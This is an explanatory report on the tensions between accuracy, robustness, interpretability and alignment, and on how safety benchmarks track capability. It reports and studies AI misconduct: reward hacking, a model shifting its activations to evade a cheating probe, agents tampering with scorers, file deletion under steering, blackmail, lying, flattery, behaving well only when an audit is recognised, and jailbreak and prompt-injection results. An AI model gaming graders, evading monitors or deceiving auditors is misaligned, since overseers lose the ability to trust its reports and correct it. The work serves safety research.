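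Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report also explains that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests left the company less certain. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he describes this kind of judgement as ultimately a matter of "vibes".

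Records of ordinary work avoid part of the problem, because they contain fewer signs that a model is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that models worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and that they did so to finish the user's task. A service producing ten million outputs a day could stay below that rate and still have several hundred workarounds daily, plus any the monitors missed.

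## How the goals help and hinder one another

Training a model to please human graders can make it less accurate, and making a model more robust may make it easier to understand. Good experiments support some of the links between the four goals, but researchers have tested others only on tiny artificial networks.

### How training exploits a reward model's mistakes

The success of RLHF depends on how robust the reward model is. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so a model trained with it could raise its score by apologizing.

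Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers much as an attacker searches for an input that fools a classifier. Suppose the hospital's agent has to explain its rankings, and the staff who compared explanations usually preferred the longer one. The reward model learns to give longer explanations higher scores. At first the agent writes fuller explanations, which doctors find useful. Later, in what researchers call over-optimisation, it writes three pages about every patient and its score keeps rising even though the doctors have stopped reading.

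Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing how good the answers really are at each stage of training, and asking people that often would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the score that the large one gave, which counts as the true reward. It followed this law:

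true reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the distance that training has moved the model, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The researchers fitted α and β to their data. Roughly, α is the early benefit of training and β is the damage from the reward model's errors. (The RLHF objective uses the letter β for something else, the weight of the penalty for drifting.)

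With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the slope of the curve, α − β − β ln d, is zero when ln d = 1, so true reward peaks at about 1.36 near d = 2.7. It falls to about 1 at d = 5 and back to zero near d = 7.4. At d = 10 it is −1.5, so the trained model is worse than the one the developers started with. Meanwhile the score from the small reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

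Larger reward models had almost the same α but a smaller β. If β were 0.4 in the example, true reward would peak near d = 4.5, at about 1.8. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller β as greater robustness, so in this setting a more robust reward model directly improves alignment. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

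In these experiments, the drift penalty in RLHF, which is meant to prevent over-optimisation, had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't produce more true reward at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. It looks more promising for developers to pause, collect new comparisons of the model's current answers and train a new reward model, so that no single round goes past its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one run to d = 7.4 gains no true reward, while four rounds that cover the same total distance gain about 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which nobody had checked.

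The experiment's main limit is that it uses a substitute for human graders, so it can't capture cases in which people are themselves fooled, as they were by the robot hand that seemed to hold a ball. Gao and colleagues also caution that their law may break down for models that can manipulate a grader on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents spent days trying to fool or tamper with a scorer, which suggests that such models now exist.

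Later research found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, although a simpler curve fitted about as well. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

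Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. With M comparisons, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(d², ln M)

Moving away from the starting model helps until d² is about as large as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. After that, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, raises √ln M by 40%. Their data fit ln M almost as well as √ln M, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly either way. They too used a large reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted the starting model's answers instead of training a new model.

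### What Anthropic found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers also need to know whether alignment training has worked. The sandbox tests of 2026 did not make clear how much of the improvement in Claude models came from better values and how much from the models getting better at recognizing tests. Anthropic had used interpretability to tell these explanations apart in an older model. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internal workings.

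During training, Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to remark that it was being tested, and models that make such remarks rarely go on to do harm. Discarding every run with such a remark would not have helped the auditors if the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

Researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of a model with the final one. On scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, some of the features that had strengthened most represented fake or suspicious content, fiction, and machine-generated text. These features had hardly changed on ordinary documents.

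The auditors then collected fourteen directions in the model's activations that might represent the idea that a situation isn't real. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the auditors took the activations for a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and subtracted the activations for a sentence announcing a real one. They steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the tests.

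The main test had 100 invented scenarios. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's techniques to students. A scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance period comes first, during which deletions leave no record. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led the model to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. In the scenario about leaked techniques, it deleted the incriminating files. Steering away from ten randomly chosen features caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model probably wasn't enough to explain the increase.

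If sampling error were the only source of uncertainty, a score of zero in 100 would suggest a true rate below about 3%. The steered model reached 8% to 9%, so testing more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't have removed the main uncertainty. That rate was the worst of fourteen results, however, and most of the others were between zero and 5%. It is a better measure of how misleading the score could be than of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in real use.

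The audit also found real improvement. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. On a test of research sabotage, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. Suppression affected an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 more than the final one, which suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Mowshowitz agreed that test recognition wasn't the main cause of the improvement, pointing out that scores had also improved in situations the model couldn't have distinguished from real use.

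The effect may not involve deceit. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggests that noticing a test may remind it of its principles. When steering led to bad behaviour, the model mostly followed harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own. The steering may also have affected more than test recognition. The steering direction could combine the idea of a test with that of behaving ethically. Steering could also have weakened the model's reasoning, which might explain why it deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

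Newer models distinguish tests from real use even better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish the two, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Training a model to satisfy an interpretability tool

If a probe can detect misbehaviour, developers can use it to penalise the model during training, but the probe then becomes part of the reward, and the model can learn to exploit its errors as it can with any other grader. The same problem arises when developers penalise admissions of misbehaviour in a chain of thought.

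In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on coding problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. They penalised it whenever a monitor detected cheating. The monitor was either a probe or a larger language model that read the answers. They ran each experiment ten times, and with either monitor the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

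The model came to evade the probe in two steps. It first cheated in ways the probe already tended to miss. Once cheating had become common, the model's activations shifted so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have using the original model's activations. Wong and colleagues are more concerned about this shift, because it could also disable other interpretability tools without leaving any trace in the model's answers.

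In a further comparison, simulated monitors that made random mistakes and were right only 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random errors because they have no pattern, but a real probe makes the same mistake every time the model uses the same trick. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up during training.

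This is a problem for Amodei's proposal to scan a model, train away whatever the scan finds and scan it again. If the second scan finds nothing, training may have removed the fault, or it may only have made the fault undetectable to the scanner. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by keeping some tools out of training and using them only for the final check, as long as changes that hide a fault from one tool don't also hide it from the others.

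Models trained against a probe don't always learn to evade it. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a probe worked as a source of reward. The researchers ran it on a frozen copy of the model, so training could not change the activations it examined. The model could still have evaded the probe by writing different text, but they found that learning the intended behaviour was easier, though they add that more training might change this. Wong and colleagues found that a probe trained on examples of the exact form of cheating was much more effective, and that including easier problems made cheating less common, presumably because honest work then earned reward more often.

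### Why robust models may be easier to understand

Robustness and interpretability may support each other more directly. Tsipras and colleagues, whose blood-test example showed how robustness can reduce accuracy, also found an unexpected benefit of adversarial training. The small pixel changes that most affect an image classifier's answer match what people notice in a picture much better when the classifier has been adversarially trained than when it has had standard training. When the researchers made larger changes to fool adversarially trained classifiers, the altered images often looked to people like the object the classifier mistook them for.

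*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reported that the features inside such models are also easier for people to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how far this holds, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about nine image models. Participants saw pictures that strongly or weakly activated one unit of a model, then said which of two new pictures would activate it more.

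Some participants saw synthetic pictures that the researchers had generated to activate the unit. These participants understood an adversarially trained model significantly better than its ordinary version. Other participants saw real photographs, and the differences between models were mostly not significant. Photographs were more helpful overall for every model. So robustness clearly made synthetic pictures more informative, but there is much less evidence that it made the model itself easier to understand.

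One theory attributes both fragility and opacity to superposition, in which a model packs more features into its activations than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different features then have to overlap. When the model reads off how active one feature is, it gets

reading = the feature's own activity + sum of (another feature's activity × its overlap)

Suppose 200 features each overlap by 0.05 with the hospital agent's feature for "urgent". An ordinary letter might fully activate three of them, adding 0.15 in total to the reading for "urgent". An attacker who raises all 200 by a tenth of full strength adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a fully active "urgent" feature. The same overlaps make single neurons hard to interpret.

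The evidence for this theory is good in very small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, although the researchers hesitated to say how far this explains real attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed that increasing superposition made networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition in them.

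In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues removed superposition from a small artificial classifier by giving it as many dimensions as classes. None of 1,000 attacks on it succeeded. They also trained image classifiers on ten types of object and limited the last stage to a few dimensions. With two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Some attacks still succeeded against the classifiers with more dimensions, so overlap at this stage can't be the only weakness. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

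*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers a possible reason why adversarial training reduces superposition. In its test, another artificial network had 30 strong features and 70 that were weak enough for an attacker to disrupt easily. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to pack together. This fits the blood-test example, in which a robust system has to ignore hundreds of weak hints. If real models work the same way, they become more robust and easier to interpret by discarding information that would have made them more accurate. But the strong features in this test were thirty times as strong as the weak ones, and real features may not divide so clearly.

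Evidence from language models is only starting to appear. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on the same additional text, but trained one adversarially to make it robust. Both copies could still complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name more than 99% of the time. The robust copy used 26% fewer features to do this.

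The more important question is whether the mechanism was also simpler. Elimadi looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced a given share of the behaviour:

| Share of behaviour reproduced | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 connections | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Robustness didn't help with a rough explanation, but it made the circuit four to eight times smaller for a nearly complete one, which safety work is more likely to need. The robust copy did worse than the ordinary copy on another task, completing a date range with a later year (0.442 versus 0.671). Elimadi also attacked the model's internal representation of words instead of sending it misleading text, so the experiment doesn't show that resistance to prompt injection would bring the same benefit.

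No one can yet measure superposition directly in a large model. Gorton and Lewis had to infer it in a real image classifier from how well sparse autoencoders reproduced the classifier's activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the evidence from deep networks as less direct than that from toy models. Another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models.

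### How alignment training affects confidence and honesty

Human preferences are an imperfect guide to what is true, so training on them can make a model less accurate, for example by worsening its calibration. Suppose the hospital's starting model answers "urgent" for a certain kind of letter 70% of the time, and 70% of those patients are urgent. The reward model scores "urgent" one point higher than "not urgent", perhaps because graders dislike hesitation about serious illness. With the weight of the drift penalty at 0.25, the RLHF formula makes the trained model answer "urgent" 99% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new about these patients and only 70% of them are urgent.

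OpenAI saw this kind of loss in GPT-4. The model's confidence closely matched its results on exam questions after pretraining, but less closely after later training. The loss doesn't have to be permanent, since Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in newer agents.

Flattery is another effect. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward agreement. Wong and colleagues built a version of this problem in which a model answers medical questions from patients who suggest their own diagnoses, which are right half of the time. An answer gets one point if it matches the doctor's and half a point if it is wrong but agrees with the patient.

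A model that always agrees with the patient scores an average of 0.75 points. A model that ignores the suggestion scores roughly its own accuracy, so flattery scores higher than honest judgement unless the model is right more than about 75% of the time. In the experiment, training did make the model follow patients' wrong suggestions. By this reasoning, training should encourage flattery most on questions the model finds hard, which are also the ones where patients most need an independent opinion. The half-point reward is an assumption of the experiment, though, and nobody knows how large the equivalent reward is in commercial training.

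Developers can train models to flatter less, but they can overdo it. Anthropic reports that flattery and hallucination both fell markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, while excessively discouraging or moralising replies became slightly more common. The company had seen a hint of this in Sonnet 4.5. When its auditors artificially exaggerated the difference between that model and earlier versions, the altered model was blunter and sometimes offered mistaken users a "reality check". Anthropic took this as a sign that measures against flattery could make a model rude if taken too far.

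### What readable and aligned models give up

Developers can also design a model to be easier to interpret from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that OpenAI researchers trained with most of the weights, the adjustable numbers that connect one part of a model to another, fixed at zero. With so few connections, a model has to keep separate mechanisms apart. The circuits for simple tasks were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled only the small circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, which showed that the model relied on the circuit.

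A weight fixed at zero can't store anything, so a sparse model is less capable than an ordinary model of the same size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, but it also says that such models retain only "some language modeling capability". The sixteenfold figure comes from comparing models that predict text equally well, so it leaves out the extra size or training that the sparse ones needed to match the others.

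Developers could avoid this drawback by using sparse models only for study. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. People could then examine the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one they use. That would work only if the two models performed tasks in the same way.

Making models more accurate doesn't by itself seem to make them easier to understand. The nine image models in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues ranged from about 60% to 85% in accuracy, yet none was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old at the time. With synthetic pictures, the more accurate models were if anything harder to understand.

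The alignment tax is the performance a model loses through alignment training. For reasoning models, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines a "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

The size of the tax varies a great deal. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), researchers turned up the strength of alignment in two small models from 0 to 2:

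| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 82.2 → 65.5 | 57.0 → 54.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 71.4 → 69.3 | 59.8 → 60.0 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 56.4 → 61.1 | 54.3 → 61.1 |

The same method lowered one model's maths score by almost 17 points and the other's by about two, but it made both more truthful. Alignment can therefore raise accuracy on one test while lowering it on another.

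*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that later safety training restored its safety but reduced its reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks. Two sets of safety examples were tested, and the one that made the model safer also reduced its accuracy more. The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

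That condition matters because developers can train in other ways. The method in *SAVeR²* is meant to avoid the tax by rewarding safe behaviour and general ability together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, argues that the tax depends on how developers train and test a model, and that nobody should assume it is unavoidable. The measured figures come mostly from small models, so they are weak evidence of what leading companies lose. They also exclude losses from separate safeguards, such as those on Claude Fable 5.1.

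### Which links are established

In this table, "established" means that experiments have shown the effect in the systems named, and "conjecture" means that the effect is still a guess in other systems.

| Goals | Link | Established | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and alignment | A more robust reward model allows more training before true quality falls | With a large reward model standing in for people | That the same law holds for models able to manipulate their graders |
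| Interpretability and alignment | Examining a model can show that good test scores depend partly on recognising the test | In Claude Sonnet 4.5, on some tests | How much this matters in real use |
| Interpretability and alignment | Training against a probe can teach a model to evade it | In a small model | How often this would happen in frontier models |
| Robustness and interpretability | Adversarial training makes features easier to recognise | In image models, with synthetic pictures | That it makes large language models easier to understand |
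| Robustness and interpretability | Superposition causes both fragility and opacity | In toy networks | That it is a main cause in large language models |
| Accuracy and alignment | Training on preferences can cause overconfidence and flattery | That both can happen | How large the effects are in current commercial models |
| Accuracy and alignment | Alignment training can lower scores on other tasks | In small models, by very different amounts | That the loss is unavoidable |
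| Accuracy and interpretability | Sparse models are easier to read but less capable | In small language models | That bridges can make ordinary models readable at no cost |
| Accuracy and robustness | Resisting attacks can cost accuracy on ordinary inputs | In image classifiers and one mathematical example | That current language models face the same limit |

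## How to tell progress in safety from progress in capability

A goal doesn't need priority if companies make progress towards it whenever they train a more capable model. Greater capability would probably correct the fault in the hospital agent that misjudged a man's anaemia, but not in the one that learned to shorten the queue. Anyone dividing money among the goals would want to know in advance which faults a more capable model will correct.

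Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities. Suppose a company trains a larger model that scores higher on a safety test, then announces that its AI has become safer. If every larger model scores higher on that test, the company has done nothing for safety in particular. Presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety is called safetywashing. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, expecting that more people would overstate how much their projects helped alignment as it attracted more money and attention. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general ability.

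### From a table of scores to one correlation

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of school maths, medical questions and common sense. They arranged the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Then they rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

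The next step reduces each row to a single number. Principal component analysis looks for twelve weights, whose squares add up to 1, that make the sum

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

vary as much as possible from model to model. Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and the winning set of weights is the first principal component. With just two benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together, both weights would be about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. In the real data this one number captured about 71% of the variation among chat models, far more than it could have if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills. Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open model at the time, scored 4.85, and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

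The last step compares the capability score with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, as long as there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models are ranked 1 to 5 by capability. If their ranks on one safety benchmark are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, the squared differences add up to 2, and the Spearman correlation is ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. This benchmark ranks the models almost exactly as a capability test would. If their ranks on another safety benchmark are 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3, the squared differences add up to 26, and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. More capable models tend to do slightly worse on this benchmark.

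Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%, and they call anything below 40% low. For comparison, they note that scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average.

### Which safety scores rose with capability

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now historical, but they changed how researchers interpret safety scores. The last two correlations in this table use accuracy on MMLU exam questions instead of the capability score.

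| Benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm while playing text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
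| Brier score | Calibration mixed with accuracy | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% |

The correlations with training compute were similar for most of the benchmarks, so a company could have improved its results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by spending more on training.

The results for robustness depended on the attack. ANLI, a collection of reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5%. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading rewording to parts of a standard language test, had a correlation of 65.5%. Those parts had a correlation of 61.7% without the attacks, so adding the attacks barely changed what the test measured. A version of AdvGLUE with stronger attacks had a correlation of 45.8%. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, gave negative correlations. The correlation was −31.4% for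 prompts written by people, −42.8% for prompts refined by another AI model and −28.4% for strings of text found by automated search.

Image classifiers showed the same split. Among 63 adversarially trained classifiers, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with performance on naturally difficult photographs and −41.8% with performance on images with tiny, calculated changes. A developer who reported only the older tests could have shown robustness improving with every model while jailbreaks remained as effective as before.

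Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general capability and computation. They are especially critical of alignment benchmarks. People prefer cleverer assistants, so these score higher on tests of preference such as MT-Bench, whatever they are trying to do. That is a reason to distrust MT-Bench as a measure of alignment, but it isn't evidence that alignment rises with capability. The agent that shortens the hospital's queue would do well on MT-Bench because it gives sound answers to medical questions.

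The results also tentatively suggest that tests of whether a model knows what is right relate to capability differently from tests of whether it tends to do it. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, and better-informed models do better on it. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what models do, and more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how each new benchmark correlates with capability, since plausible arguments had often failed to predict this.

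Developers have sometimes reported scores that track capability as measures of safety. One part of BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions whose answers are stated in the text. BBQ's creators included this part as a reading test to compare with the ambiguous questions that reveal bias, and its correlation with capability is 76.8%. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety metric. They recommend that every new safety benchmark come with its correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve.

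### What a correlation can't settle

To judge a safety method, one has to compare the same model with and without it. A high correlation between safety scores and capability across models doesn't show that the method is useless. Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test of honesty, in the same order as their capability, so the rank correlation is 1. If a new training method adds 15 points to each score, all five models are more honest, but the correlation is still 1.

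This matters for GPQA, which is on the list because its creators hoped researchers would use it to study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. A model's raw score on GPQA measures its knowledge, but an experiment could keep the models fixed and test whether a new way of supervising them helps people get more right answers. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop following rules like "keep the model fixed" once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early research on how image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used scores that corrected for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. Their reply strongly supports building better benchmarks but gives little reason to abandon research on supervision.

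A correlation also doesn't show what causes it. The companies that can afford the most computation may also do the most safety training, in which case safety would stop rising with capability if they stopped that training. Anthropic's experience in 2025 fits this explanation. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, recalls that several of the early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning behaved in worrying ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, for instance, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Over the next six months, automated audits found much less misalignment in each new Claude model.

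Leike attributes improved alignment to simple interventions aimed at particular faults. After Anthropic added training data about situations that had led models to blackmail and similar misconduct, such behaviour fell to "essentially 0" in its tests. A chart of those six months would show alignment and capability rising together, but on his account the alignment work caused the improvement. He also thinks it would be fairly easy to make an equally capable but malicious version of Claude. Leike is judging his own company's work, however, and part of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested, though he thinks only a small part did.

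A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark a good measure of safety. Scores assigned by coin toss would be unrelated to both. Chance can also produce fairly large correlations in small samples. If two rankings of 26 independent models were unrelated, their correlation would fall between about −39% and 39% in 95% of cases. Two of the three jailbreak results are within that range. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models come from the same families.

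In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first tested seven models and found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless actions and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

A more serious problem is that a property may track capability only until models learn to deceive. Imagine that the hospital audits ten successive agents to see how often they falsify the arrival dates of referrals. The first eight can't tell an audit from ordinary work, and their rate of falsification falls steadily from 40% to 5%. The ninth recognises the audit and leaves every date alone until the auditors leave, then starts falsifying them again. The audit scores keep improving in perfect correlation with capability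 while real behaviour gets worse, and the hospital could not have predicted this from the first eight results.

Current models often recognise when they are being tested, and several researchers expect present trends to become less informative as models get stronger. Leike says today's alignment work is "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models do. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that much would start to break down with very superhuman models, and Amodei expects some problems to appear particularly when systems become more powerful than humans.

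*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, was more hopeful because models had not yet shown much scheming or collusion, so developers could use some models to monitor others. It also warned that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, largely to learn how to fool a scorer, so the post's reassurance is now weaker.

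### Safety scores that disagree with one another

Reviews published in 2026 found that safety benchmarks do not measure a single property, which makes it harder to determine how safety changes with capability.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and compares twelve models on four of them. The four rankings agreed no better than chance. Their Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model when users asked for harmful tasks, but the safest in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection.

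Two tests of the same risk produced the sharpest contradiction. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all 50 attacks in InjecAgent, a prompt injection test, but every attack on them in AgentDojo succeeded. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by saying that very capable agents follow all the instructions they read, including the attacker's. That explanation is incomplete, since the same agents ignored the attacker in InjecAgent. Ten of the twelve models also got a perfect score on InjecAgent, so it could contribute little to any ranking.

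Part of the disagreement comes from how benchmarks grade answers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) paired the questions from each of five popular benchmarks with the grading method from each, and ran all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Changing the grading method affected the scores more than changing the questions did. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, hate or political campaigning, where more depends on context.

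A safety score may measure a developer's filters rather than the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, but only because their developers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Among models judged on their own behaviour, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Filters protect users, but those perfect scores are not evidence that more capable models are safer.

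Averaging several tests can make safety harder to measure. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared how models ranked on newly written attack prompts with how they ranked on an average of established safety tests, and found almost no correlation (−0.04). One reason was that the average mixed tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with tests of whether it can recognise harmful content. Qwen 3.5 models refused so consistently that there was little text for the second kind of test to examine, so they scored poorly on it.

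In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know well, and 79% report simple pass or fail rates, which leave out how serious a failure is and how often the situation arises. To show why frequency matters, they multiplied a model's failure rate on each topic by the share of real conversations that involve it. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate. Hateful requests are also nearly three times as common in real conversations, so the model would give about six times as many harmful answers about hate as about self-harm.

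### How safety moves with capability in agents

The choice of score can decide whether safety seems to rise with capability at all. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues checked, shows a model records of what agents have done and asks whether each is safe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

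F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower. Across models, F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76, so by this measure safety closely tracks knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated with MMLU at only +0.16, although it is calculated from the same answers as F1.

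Weak models can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each one they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on other tests, had the highest safety score of 18 models, 0.89. Most benchmarks can't reveal this problem because they don't check whether the agent can do useful work. Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 benchmarks measured only safety. They recommend comparing the safety of agents that are equally good at harmless tasks.

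Wang and colleagues then compared models' knowledge with their behavior. Across 20 models, scores on exam and science questions correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Across 21 models, the same scores correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the better-informed models tended to behave worse. When the researchers expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though this change may be due to chance. Each model took each test only once, and exam scores are a rough measure of skill as an agent.

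Who developed a model seemed to matter more than how much the model knew. Among models with similar exam scores, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the differences in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of the differences in resistance to jailbreaks. The comparison included only seven developers, but it fits the idea that companies' training choices, and not just model size, affect how safely models behave.

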